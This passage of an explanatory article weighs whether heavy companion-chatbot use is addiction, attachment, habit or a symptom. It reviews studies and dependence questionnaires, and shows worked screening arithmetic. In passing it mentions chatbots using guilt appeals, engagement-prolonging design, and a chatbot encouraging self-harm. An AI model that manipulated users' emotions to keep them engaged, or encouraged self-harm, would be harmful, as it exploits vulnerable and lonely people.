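|---|---|---|
| What does the person miss? | One companion and their shared history | Having something to open and do |
| Would another chatbot help? | No, it feels like a stranger | Yes, and quickly |
| What sets off the distress? | Reminders, such as a song or an old joke | The times and places where they used to chat |
| What happened before the loss? | They could put it down at bedtime or on holiday | They repeatedly failed to cut back |

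The warehouse worker, who swaps characters every few days, would probably be restless without his app but would not mourn any of the characters. Some people will show both compulsion and grief. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a user who kept feeding old conversations into new chatbots to revive a companion, watched her "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

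In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, one measurement can support both views. Over the four weeks, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. But they measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, which is also their measure of separation distress, a mark of attachment. In a long marriage, too, the excitement can fade while the attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues accept this comparison but point out that, unlike partners in a good marriage, their participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

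### Cutting someone off suddenly

If a boy is attached to an AI companion, deleting the app may be more like giving away the dog while he is at school than confiscating a toy, though his mother may think she is doing the latter. He may then have nobody to tell, because the companion was the one he told things to.

Kelly and colleagues recommend advance notice, a gradual reduction, a proper goodbye and other support arranged before the end. They advise extra care with people who have suicidal thoughts, severe depression or a recent crisis. They took these ideas largely from psychotherapy and have not tested them on people attached to chatbots. Still, giving notice and allowing a goodbye take little effort. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to a chatbot they had used for a month.

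Gradual reduction also has a risk, because it can leave the person hoping the companion will return. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of a companion and found that people who thought the loss was reversible tended to get stuck trying to repair it. Those who saw it as final more often moved towards acceptance, and those who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. A vague promise that the app might come back "when things improve" could therefore be worse than a fixed date the person helped choose.

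Stopping can hurt even when the user chooses to stop. One married father in these posts had role-played as a prince with a loyal female knight, noticed how much time he was spending on the role-play, and uninstalled the app. He felt empty and broken afterwards. His family might have taken his low mood as proof of addiction, although he had just shown that he could stop.

Kelly and colleagues think saved conversations can ease the transition, but the user who kept reviving her companion used them to do it. A few printed pages may be a safer keepsake than a file that another chatbot can load.

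None of this is a reason to leave a dangerous chatbot running. If it is encouraging someone to hurt themselves, waiting is riskier than cutting off access, but the person will need company and professional help when the conversations stop.

### Whether the comfort lasts

People can hold the attachment view without thinking the bond itself is harmful. De Freitas would remove guilt appeals and abrupt updates but preserve the kinds of attachment that help people. Grohol suggests that a steady, unthreatening relationship with a chatbot could be valuable for people whose earlier attachments were insecure or traumatic. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the chatbot had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. In another, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students without one.

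Reviews of the research are more cautious. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) mapped 58 sources and found only emerging evidence that companion apps reduce loneliness in the long term. In *Human 2.0?*, Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026) conclude from preliminary findings that AI may help most when it supports human relationships rather than replacing them.

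Critics reply that harm can follow early comfort. A person who feels better after every conversation has no obvious reason to stop, even if they see their friends a little less each month. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) gives this warning based on social media posts and users' own accounts.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports only the first half of the argument. Warm chatbots improved people's mood at first, but this effect shrank over the month. By the end, people with warm chatbots were no better or worse off in mental health or loneliness than people with cold ones. People assigned to discuss their feelings finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, apparently because the politics group had improved. Four weeks of short conversations did little measurable damage,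 but heavier use over a year might do more. The loneliness trials discussed later bear on that possibility.

### What to look for

An observer who takes the attachment view would watch what the person does after talking to the chatbot. If a teenager calms down and then goes to apologise to her brother, the chatbot is working as a secure base. Grohol similarly distinguishes people who use a companion as a bridge back to others from those who use it as a retreat from them.

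Many people open a chatbot after bad news, but the most telling sign of a retreat is that they will turn to nobody else. If the widow's brother went into hospital and she told her Replika but did not ring her sister, that would be more worrying than her spending another twenty minutes a night on the app.

Substitution is easier to see, as long as the observer knows what used to help the person. For example, a man who always went for a run after a bad day might now go to his room and type to a chatbot. If someone had no friends or hobbies before using the chatbot, it has not replaced anything, though it may still make finding them harder.

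Secrecy is weaker evidence because people hide these relationships out of embarrassment, and the gaming specialists gave deception little diagnostic value. Attachment researchers would care less about whether someone hides their chatbot use than about whether they now confide in the chatbot instead of people. A relative may notice that the person has stopped sharing news, for example when she hears from a neighbour that her brother lost his job three weeks ago.

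The person may also start comparing people unfavourably with the chatbot. Grohol warns that someone used to a partner with endless patience and no needs may come to see the ordinary friction of a human relationship as abnormal. The comparison is common and often harmless. The Khazanah Research Institute describes a survey of almost 3,000 people in which 43% of users thought AI companions were better listeners than people, and 21% of those with an AI romantic partner preferred talking to the AI. A single remark such as "at least she listens" therefore means little. It is more serious when the person acts on the comparison, for instance by dropping an old friend who took a day to reply.

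## The case that heavy use is a habit or a symptom

Sceptics doubt that something has gone wrong between the person and the chatbot, as both the addiction and attachment views hold. They think most heavy users have a habit, such as asking ChatGPT before thinking, which may do them some harm but is not an illness, and that many of the others talk to a chatbot because they are lonely, depressed or frightened. The student who asked ChatGPT about his essays until three in the morning fits this account well, because his trouble was the exams and he stopped when they ended.

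### The argument against "ChatGPT addiction"

Much of the debate goes back to Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. Their argument has two premises:

1. Researchers should call a behaviour addictive only if they have convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.
2. Research on ChatGPT and other chatbots does not provide that evidence.

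Some critics conclude that researchers should not label intensive or habitual chatbot use an addiction. They warn that the label may lead people to get treatment they don't need and governments to over-regulate a useful tool.

Few defenders of the addiction view would reject the first premise. It resembles the ICD-11 rules for gaming disorder, although those accept either distress or impairment. Brand and colleagues, who developed the I-PACE model, also put impairment first. *Does nose spray addiction exist?* reports that they would recognise a new behavioural addiction only if it harms people's daily lives, current theories of addiction explain it, and it involves the same mechanisms as other addictions. The same paper found that overuse of nose spray has all six of Griffiths' components, but still called for more research on the mechanisms.

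The second premise depends on what counts as evidence. By early 2025 researchers had produced at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a more recent review, describes others borrowed from research on gaming and social media. In remarks quoted in Bursa's *Study* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández objected that using the substance use criteria is "like diagnosing dance addiction using the same criteria as heroin". A keen dancer thinks about dancing all day, feels better when she dances and wants to dance more. She could score highly on such a questionnaire without having lost anything she cares about.

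Borrowing criteria can be reasonable. DSM-5 puts gambling disorder in the same chapter as alcohol and drug disorders, and few psychiatrists object. But clinicians had already seen gamblers lose their savings and their marriages, so they knew without a questionnaire that gambling could ruin people.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues also point out that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics. The term "internet addiction disorder" reportedly began as a joke in 1995, when, according to the British Psychological Society, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted satirical criteria for it on a psychology bulletin board. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they can't show that the current concern is unfounded.

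### How to diagnose an addiction to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) used another joke to show how easily borrowed criteria can classify people as addicts. For *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, they took four published questionnaires about social media and replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends". This gave them 37 statements, including "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". They had 807 people, recruited through 11 British universities, rate the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

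The team then applied two scoring rules from research on Facebook addiction. Both rules count an answer of 3, "neither agree nor disagree", as a symptom.

| Rule | Answers of 3 or more needed | People classed as addicted to their friends |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 19 of 37 | 558 (69%) |
| Strict | 37 of 37 | 5 (0.6%) |

The same answers therefore produced more than a hundred times as many addicts under one rule as under the other.

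Under the lenient rule, a person can count as an addict without reporting any harm. Twenty of the statements are about thinking of friends, craving their company or seeing them out of boredom. Someone who answered "neither agree nor disagree" to 19 of those, and strongly disagreed with every statement about lost sleep, neglected work or ignored relatives, would meet the rule.

The questionnaire also passed several standard checks. People's scores were fairly stable over four weeks, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86, and higher scorers tended to have spent more time with friends in the previous week. Such checks can show that a questionnaire measures something consistently, but not that it measures an illness.

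The joke only partly applies to chatbots. Much of the 69% comes from counting neutral answers as symptoms, which a chatbot questionnaire need not do. The statements about harm also worked better than the total score suggests, since people mostly disagreed that friends disrupted their lives (an average of 2.4 out of 5) but leaned towards agreeing that they thought about friends a lot (3.3). Almost everyone also accepts that friends are good for people, while researchers still disagree about whether chatbots are.

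A team led by Ciudad-Fernández later found a similar division in answers about social media. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) re-analysed a 2017 survey of 190,335 pupils (average age 13.6) in 40 countries. In most regions, a model that separated salience (thinking about social media a lot) and tolerance (wanting ever more of it) from the other signs of addiction fitted the answers best. Pupils who showed either of these two signs were hardly any worse off in sleep, mental health or life satisfaction.

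Salience was the most common sign that Shen and colleagues found in the Reddit studies of chatbot addiction. If it is as weakly related to harm with chatbots as it seems to be with social media, their figure of 55% reflects enthusiasm more than harm. However, the other signs were also only weakly related to harm in the pupils, and separating the two groups of signs improved the statistical fit only slightly. The study of pupils therefore supports doubts about total scores more strongly than it supports any new checklist.

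### When the chatbot is a way of coping

In his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Excessive internet use* (2014), Kardefelt Winther argued that researchers who describe heavy internet use as an addiction neglect people's reasons for it. He presented an alternative, the theory of compensatory internet use, in *A conceptual and methodological critique of internet addiction research* (2013). According to this theory, people go online to escape a problem or relieve a low mood. This sometimes causes further trouble, but they may carry on because they are still getting something they need.

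Suppose classmates are bullying a fourteen-year-old girl, and she spends every evening talking to a chatbot that is kind to her. Her parents think she can't put her phone down, so they take it away. The bullying continues, and she has lost the chatbot's comfort. If the theory is right that her heavy use is a response to the bullying, her parents should have gone to the school first.

Researchers can test the theory by asking people why they go online. If it is right, unhappy people should be more likely to use a chatbot for escape or company, and those motives should lead to problems. Using it for fun or work should matter much less. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which escape and social motives connected poor mental health with later dependence on AI, while entertainment and practical motives did not.

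The addiction view and the compensatory view disagree most sharply over whether coping is a sign of addiction. Griffiths counts using an activity to change one's mood as a component of addiction. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* describes a definition of behavioural addiction that excludes behaviour resulting from a coping strategy, whether or not the strategy helps. That definition also excludes behaviour that an underlying disorder can explain, behaviour the person has deliberately chosen, and intense involvement that causes no impairment or distress. When the warehouse worker opens his role-play app after his supervisor humiliates him, Griffiths's definition would treat this as evidence of addiction, while the other would treat it as a reason not to call his use an addiction.

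Ruling out compulsion whenever someone uses the app to cope seems too broad. Doctors accept that people who drink to forget their troubles can still be alcoholics. A more useful test would be what happens when the trouble ends. If the warehouse worker moves to a kinder supervisor and loses interest in the app within a few weeks, the sceptics were probably right about him. If he is still deleting and reinstalling it six months later, the app has become a problem in its own right, whatever led him to start using it.

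Nobody knows how often heavy chatbot use is a habit or a symptom. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review of activities such as gaming, shopping and exercise, cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary. This slightly favours the sceptics, but people also recover from drinking problems, and according to the review, the field lacks rigorous long-term data on impairment.

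The way someone copes with a symptom can also make it worse. Shen and colleagues recorded maladaptive daydreaming in 22 entries. One writer had struggled with it for a long time before discovering Character.AI, which made it "far more intense". The daydreaming came first, so a therapist would have good reason to treat it, but it would be odd to ignore the app.

### People who feel dependent but do not score as dependent

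*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the sceptics' other explanation, habit. The researchers questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, recruiting them through a newsletter for interns and a website for research volunteers. Seventy-four agreed that they felt dependent on AI chatbots.

The researchers also asked everyone to rate their agreement with statements from existing scales of dependence and problematic use. On average, even the 74 scored on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale. Their typical answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was "strongly disagree", the same as for people who did not feel dependent. They tended to agree, however, that they became fully absorbed when using a chatbot.

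When users explained their dependence in their own words, they mostly described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, using it to save effort, and handing over work they would once have done themselves. One had relied on it completely to pass a maths class. A programmer who now mostly reviewed the chatbot's code felt their own coding skills fading. Others had begun to doubt that they had any skills without it. People who knew a dependent user noticed similar behaviour, such as a friend pausing every conversation to look up answers.

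The people who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, and the rest several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the groups. Milton and colleagues contrast this with laws in some US states that require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours. Someone who asks a chatbot forty short questions a day might never see that warning.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss part of what dependence is like, and they want new ones based on users' experience. A sceptic could reply that these people call themselves dependent on a chatbot much as a driver might call herself dependent on her satnav, and that the scales correctly did not flag them. The study included no clinical assessment that could settle this. The sceptic's reading seems plausible for someone who lets ChatGPT choose a restaurant, but less so for the participant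 who felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making any decision and also to ease their anxiety.

The study provides little evidence about compulsive attachment, because only five of its 74 participants used chatbots for company or similar purposes, such as talking to favourite characters. But it shows that a person who says "I'm dependent on it" may mean something quite different from what a psychiatrist would mean. A relative who hears the phrase should ask for an example before drawing any conclusion.

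### How well the sceptics' case holds up

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, less than two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. A lack of evidence at that point is only weak evidence that nobody was addicted, because few researchers had looked and a person can take years to lose a job or a marriage and then reach a clinic. The paper's title, which says that people are *not* becoming "AIholic", goes further than its argument allows. Bursa went further still with the headline "AI chatbots are not addictive". This objection does not undermine the paper's argument, which is only that researchers should find the evidence before using the label.

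Some of that evidence has since appeared. Shen and colleagues wrote partly in reply to this paper, and 63 of their entries describe chatbot use that interfered with other parts of life. The user whose chest hurt when doing anything but chatting reported five of Griffiths' six components at once. Clinicians have also begun to describe patients, including a man with a history of depression whose sleep and work suffered. At least some chatbot users have probably lost control or come to harm.

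These accounts count much less against the idea that heavy use is a symptom. The user with the chest pain also said that AI chats were the only thing that still excited them. Supporters of the addiction view would call that salience, but losing pleasure in everything else is also a classic sign of depression. We can't tell from one post whether the heavy use or the loss of pleasure came first, or whether each was making the other worse.

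Some researchers now focus more on the product than on its users. In Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), one researcher accepts that the science is unsettled but says there is strong evidence that generative AI has addictive properties. This could be true even if very few people are addicted. For example, a chatbot's design may lead nearly everyone to stay ten minutes longer than they meant to. Users could fairly blame the designers for that, but it wouldn't mean they had a disorder.

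Shen and colleagues also warn that too much caution can leave real problems undiagnosed. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but most sceptics don't propose that. A doctor can treat insomnia or depression without deciding whether chatbot addiction exists, and ask about chatbots without a diagnosis in mind. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* reports a proposal that clinicians consider problematic chatbot use a possible risk factor when they assess someone whose mental state is disturbed, and begin with gentle questions.

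If the warehouse worker has no other disorder, a clinician who insists that heavy use must be a symptom would look for an illness behind it, find none and send him home. People like him are the most likely to lose out. Vasiliu suggests a reasonable compromise, in which clinicians look for four provisional features without declaring a new disorder: loss of control, functional impairment, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite knowing the harm. The warehouse worker would show at least two of these, and he deserves help with them whatever they are called.

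### Looking for the trouble behind the use

A sceptic would first ask what was happening in the person's life when the use increased. A new school, a redundancy or a break-up in the same month is a useful clue, and so is the pattern of use since then. If a son talks to a chatbot all night during term but forgets about it at his cousins' house in August, his mother should find out what is wrong at school before she worries about the app.

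It also helps to ask, out of curiosity rather than as an accusation, what the person gets from the chatbot. Someone who says "it helps me sleep" probably needs different help from someone who says "it's the only one who doesn't laugh at me." Someone who says "it's quicker than looking things up" may need no help.

Sceptics still take some warning signs seriously. In Diari Valencia's *UV debunks myth about social media*, Ciudad-Fernández says he would worry about a young person who tries to cut down and fails, has serious arguments about their use, lies about it, feels bad without it, gives up studies or hobbies for it, or regularly uses it to escape problems. He would not worry just because they think about social media on waking or want a little more of it each day. His list is for social media, and the gaming specialists would give less weight to lying and escape.

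The sceptical view is riskiest when the underlying problem will not go away. Exams end, but chronic pain or the death of a child may trouble someone for years, and they could lose sleep and friends while their family waits for the cause to pass.

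## What the questionnaires can and cannot detect

A family may hope that a questionnaire can tell them whether their son has a habit, an attachment or an addiction. Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies, and that list omits several others. Most take a few minutes to complete and produce a single score.

Researchers can tell what a questionnaire score means only by comparing it with the judgement of clinicians who interviewed the same people. They have done this for gaming, but for chatbots they have mostly compared one questionnaire with another. Vasiliu describes the current evidence as "without clinical correlates".

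### What gaming research shows about cut-offs

The chatbot questionnaires are based heavily on older ones about the internet and gaming. All of these are screening tools, used to identify people who need a fuller assessment, not to diagnose them. Five of the best known are listed below.

| Tool | Items | Scoring | One item, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Addiction Test | 20 | Up to 5 points each, maximum 100 | Staying online longer than intended |
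| Compulsive Internet Use Scale | 14 | 0 to 4 points each, maximum 56 | Finding it hard to stop once online |
| Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short Form (IGDS9-SF) | 9 | 1 to 5 points each, total 9 to 45 | Needing more and more gaming to feel satisfied |
| Ten-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Test (IGDT-10) | 10 | Only "often" counts; five of nine criteria needed | Trying to play less and failing |
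| Gaming Disorder Test | 4 | 1 to 5 points each, total 4 to 20 | Carrying on despite the problems gaming has caused |

The two internet tools are too broad to reveal much about chatbot use. Someone could score highly on the Internet Addiction Test because of gambling, pornography or a companion app, and one of its questions is about checking email. The gaming tools are narrower. The IGDS9-SF and the IGDT-10 follow the nine DSM-5 criteria described earlier, and the Gaming Disorder Test follows ICD-11.

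Researchers disagree about what score on the IGDS9-SF indicates a problem. Players rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past 12 months, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). *Measurement Invariance of the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short-Form* recommends classifying players as having a problem only if they answer "very often" to at least five items, because DSM-5 requires five criteria, but notes that no clinical data supported any cut-off at the time. *Relationships between Severity of Internet Gaming Disorder* treats any total above 21 as problematic gaming. *Clarification of the Cut-off Score for Nine-Item Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short Form* puts the cut-off at 32.

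The answers of three invented players show how much the choice matters.

| Answers to the nine items | Total | Above 21? | 32 or more? | Five "very often"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five "sometimes", four "rarely" | 23 | Yes | No | No |
| Five "often", four "sometimes" | 32 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Five "very often", four "never" | 29 | Yes | No | Yes |

All three have a problem under the loosest rule, but the two stricter rules identify different people. Both stricter rules are still in use. *Latent Profiles of Motivational and Regulatory Systems* cites the cut-off of 32, and *Internalizing and externalizing pathways to internet gaming disorder* cites the five-item rule but says the scale mainly measures severity.

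The cut-off of 32 is the best supported because it is based on clinical interviews. Researchers gave the questionnaire and a structured interview to 131 people in clinical settings. Of the people with the disorder, 98.0% scored 32 or more (the sensitivity), and 91.9% of those without it scored below 32 (the specificity).

Those figures are excellent, but they evidently do not apply to every group. The same researchers gave the questionnaire to 3,742 university students and reported a prevalence of 2.9%. If the specificity among students had been 91.9%, about 8% of those without the disorder would have scored 32 or more, so the total could not have been as low as 2.9%. The questionnaire must have produced a lower rate of false alarms among students than in the clinics, probably because people who come to a clinic without a gaming disorder often have other troubles that raise their scores.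 The researchers interviewed only the clinical group, so nobody knows how many of the high-scoring students had the disorder.

### Six chatbot scales compared

No chatbot scale has been through even this much testing. The six below differ in what their makers were trying to measure.

The CAIDS, introduced in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 31 Chinese students who rated themselves as highly dependent on chatbots and on items from older addiction questionnaires. In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), including all three people who wrote *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, deliberately moved away from addiction criteria. Their scale separates instrumental dependency, such as leaning on a chatbot for decisions, from relationship dependency, such as treating it as a companion.

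Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, translated the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale into Spanish and tested it in Paraguay. Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) presented *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* at a psychology conference in Barcelona. Their very short scale, the AIED, is meant to measure emotional dependence separately from practical use and time spent.

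In the table, a "factor" is a group of items that people tend to answer alike.

| Scale | Tested on | Structure | What one item covers | Checked against a clinician's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) | 1,040 Taiwanese adults | 11 items, one factor | Preoccupation with ChatGPT | No check reported |
| Problematic Use of Conversational AI scale (PUCAI-6) | Sample not given by Vasiliu | 6 items, one total | Discomfort when unable to use the chatbot | No check reported |
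| Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS) | Four groups of Chinese students, 547 to 1,081 in each | 20 items, four factors | Feeling bad when the server is down | No, only against other questionnaires |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale (AICDS) | 200 Paraguayan students (Spanish version) | 8 items, one factor | Keeping a chatbot open in the background | No check reported; no clinical cut-off |
| LLM-D12 | 526 UK adults who used a chatbot almost daily or depended on one | 12 items, two factors | Feeling less alone, and so needing other people less | No, only against other questionnaires |
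| AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence scale (AIED) | 5,855 participants | 5 items, one factor | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | No check reported |

The AIED has by far the largest sample in the table, and the AIED paper says that the questionnaire supports screening. A large sample makes the statistics more stable, but it can't show which of the 5,855 people needed help. A clinician would learn more from interviews with a hundred high scorers and a hundred low scorers.

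### What "validated" means

The papers often call these scales "valid" and "reliable". This usually means people answer related items consistently, the items group together as the researchers expected, and scores rise and fall with scores on other questionnaires. Chen and colleagues compared the CAIDS with questionnaires on social media addiction, loneliness and insecure attachment. Yankouskaya and colleagues used questionnaires on internet addiction, trust in chatbots and attitudes to AI. These comparisons are a reasonable first step, but the joke questionnaire about addiction to friends passed similar checks.

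Researchers sometimes call a questionnaire valid even when its statistics are poor. Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026), in *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, gave the translated PCUS to 301 adults and tested whether all 11 items measure one thing. The CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.819 and should be at least 0.90. The RMSEA, another common index, was 0.178 and should be no higher than about 0.08. They describe the fit as weak to moderate but still conclude that the scale is valid and reliable, partly because it has a correlation of 0.52 with another questionnaire on AI dependence. That correlation doesn't support the scale's validity if the other questionnaire measures the wrong thing. They leave tests on clinical groups to future studies.

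Even the range of possible scores can be unclear. The original PCUS has 11 items worth 1 to 4 points each, so the maximum is 44. Vasiliu gives a maximum of 55, which would require five points per item, and Tiring and İslamoğlu mention both formats. A score of 40 is close to 44 but well short of 55, so a clinician should find out which version the person filled in.

### What the items measure

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* is a scoping review, a survey of what a field has studied so far. Its authors searched two databases in July 2025 and found 37 studies of problematic AI use. More than half of the studies involved university students, and 17 came from China. They fall into three strands:

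- *Behavioural addiction or compulsive use.* Higher scores go with depression, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem.
- *Cognitive over-reliance.* People hand their thinking over to AI. In one experiment, students who had worked with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding when they lost access to it.
- *Psychological and emotional dependence.* People bond with the chatbot. Loneliness and anxious attachment are more common among those with high scores.

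Compulsive attachment requires both a bond and failed control, so it belongs to both the emotional strand and the addiction strand. The emotional strand is smaller. Of the eight studies in the review that examined emotional dependence, five used questionnaires designed for addiction. A researcher studying whether lonely people bond with chatbots may therefore measure how often they lose track of time instead.

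The review also finds three recurring weaknesses in the questionnaires.

- *One score mixes different things.* A scale for ChatGPT dependence combined difficulty stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A lonely widow, a compulsive role-player and a busy librarian could all get the same total.
- *The items don't match the label.* One team called a factor "functional dependence", though it mostly measured trust in the chatbot's answers. Another scale for dependence overlapped heavily with anxiety about AI.
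- *Researchers reuse a scale for something else.* The makers of one "dependence on AI" scale built it around such things as fear of becoming obsolete and the need to keep up an image. Five other studies in the review used it, some for compulsive use and one for over-reliance.

These weaknesses come from the habit of borrowing criteria from research on other addictions, which the sceptics also criticise. One study of Replika users took seven of its items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

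The review's most practical criticism is that many items measure frequency or preference rather than impairment. For example, the eight statements in the AICDS are about feeling anxious without chatbots, opening one before starting work, struggling to find information without one, using one for easy tasks, preferring chatbots to other people or activities, leaving one running in the background, spending more and more time on them, and finding life without them uncomfortable. None is about failed attempts to stop, lost sleep or trouble at work.

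People rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 8 to 56. Suppose three people answer only with 1 ("strongly disagree") or 7 ("strongly agree"):

| Person | Statements they strongly agree with | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer who uses a chatbot all day and forgets it at the weekend | All except feeling anxious without it and preferring it to people | 44 |
| The warehouse worker who keeps reinstalling his role-play app | Feeling anxious without it, preferring it to people, spending more time on it, finding life uncomfortable without it | 32 |
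| The widow who talks to her Replika for twenty minutes a night | Feeling anxious without it, finding life uncomfortable without it | 20 |

The programmer gets the highest score despite having no problem. The warehouse worker, who does have one, scores 12 points lower, so any cut-off that includes him would also include the programmer.

This may help explain why Barrios and colleagues found so little connection between the AICDS and mental health. Among the 200 students in their sample, AICDS scores had a correlation of 0.07 with anxiety and 0.10 with depressive symptoms, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Nearly 60% of the students used chatbots mainly to resolve academic doubts and only 5% mainly for emotional support, so the result is weak evidence about people who are attached to a companion. Barrios and colleagues warn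 against treating ordinary study as a disorder, and *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* interprets AICDS scores as a degree of reliance, which seems right.

### Why the separate parts matter more than the total

The CAIDS includes items about harm and gives separate scores for its four factors: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. Chen and colleagues compared these scores with other problems in 892 students.

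| CAIDS factor | Correlation with poor sleep | Correlation with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Mood modification | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Uncontrollability | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Negative impact | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Students who said that chatbots were harming their lives tended to sleep badly and feel low. Those who used chatbots to cheer themselves up were only slightly worse off than others. The total score had almost no correlation with general wellbeing (−0.05), because it combines answers about harm with answers about using chatbots to feel better.

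This pattern is partly circular, since people who report harm on one questionnaire tend to report it on another. But it is consistent with the gaming specialists' doubts about escape as a warning sign, and with the survey of pupils' social media use, in which salience and tolerance had little connection with harm. Chen and colleagues counted those two features as part of "uncontrollability", so the name sounds more serious than what the items measure. The average student in another of their groups is unlikely to have lost control, yet scored 4.3 out of 6 on uncontrollability, which leans towards agreement. The same group averaged 3.4 on negative impact, just below the midpoint.

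The two halves of the LLM-D12 also need separate scores. Its participants, all heavy or self-described dependent users, tended to agree that a chatbot was their "go-to" for decisions (average 3.9 out of 6) but mostly disagreed that it made them feel less alone (2.4). A manager who relies on a chatbot for decisions and a man whose only confidant is Claude could both score 40 out of 72. Yankouskaya and colleagues stress that dependency, as they use the term, does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong.

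Neither scale captures compulsive attachment well. Chen and colleagues' 51 draft items included five on "virtual intimacy", but the final CAIDS has no factor for it. The LLM-D12 measures the bond but leaves out much of the compulsion. Its draft included an item about spending more time on the chatbot than planned. After a pilot with 27 people, the team reversed the item's meaning, partly to make it less confrontational, then dropped it when the new version failed a statistical check. They also dropped an item that was apparently about having less time for the rest of life, because it did not fit with the others.

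These were normal decisions when building a scale, but they show a limitation of the method: items are selected statistically for how similarly people answer them. An item about losing a job might fit poorly with the rest because few users have lost one, even though it could be the most important answer in the questionnaire.

Some newer scales do include the most important question, which is whether the person has tried to use AI less and failed. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* describes the 22-item AIDep-22, which has a statement about such attempts never succeeding for long. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses a five-item scale, adapted from one for smartphones, with a similar statement. A clinician could learn more from those two statements than from the whole AICDS, though both newer scales were made for AI use in general,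 not bonds with a companion.

### How often a high score is right

Suppose researchers fixed all these faults and produced a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Nobody has measured either figure for a chatbot scale, but both are realistic for a good screening tool. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* gives 85% and 84% for the AUDIT, an established drinking questionnaire, when doctors use a particular cut-off to find at-risk drinkers in primary care.

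A parent or doctor would want to know how likely it is that someone who screens positive really has the problem. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the problem is in the group:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 2% of the pupils in a school of 1,000 have the problem, the questionnaire gives a positive result for 17 of those 20 pupils. It also gives a positive result for 98 (10%) of the 980 pupils who don't have the problem. So 115 pupils screen positive, and 17 of them, about 15%, have the problem.

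| Group | People with the problem | Correct positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School, 1,000 pupils | 20 (2%) | 17 | 98 | 15% |
| Specialist clinic, 1,000 patients | 300 (30%) | 255 | 70 | 78% |
| All users of a service, 1,000,000 people | 1,500 (0.15%) | 1,275 | 99,850 | 1% |

The questionnaire is equally accurate in all three rows, but a positive result is usually right at the clinic and wrong about 99 times in 100 across a whole service.

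This happens with real questionnaires too. *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder* compared a five-item checklist for anxiety and depression with diagnostic interviews in the general population. Of every 100 people, 16 scored above the cut-off, but only about 3 of them had one of the two diagnoses. The authors point out that the other 13 might still be suffering from their symptoms. Some of the 98 pupils might likewise be lonely or sleeping badly for other reasons.

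The calculation also shows how surveys can exaggerate a problem. A newspaper that reported the school's raw results would say that 11.5% of pupils were addicted to chatbots, nearly six times the true figure. The study of Chinese adolescents that Vasiliu describes classed 17% of them as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. Without interviews, we can't tell how many of them had lost control or come to harm.

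When a problem is rare, missing fewer cases barely raises the share of positive results that are correct. With a sensitivity of 100%, the school's figure would rise only from 15% to 17%. With a specificity of 99%, it would rise to 63%, because there would be about 10 false positives instead of 98. Raising the cut-off usually improves specificity, but more of the pupils who need help would then score below it.

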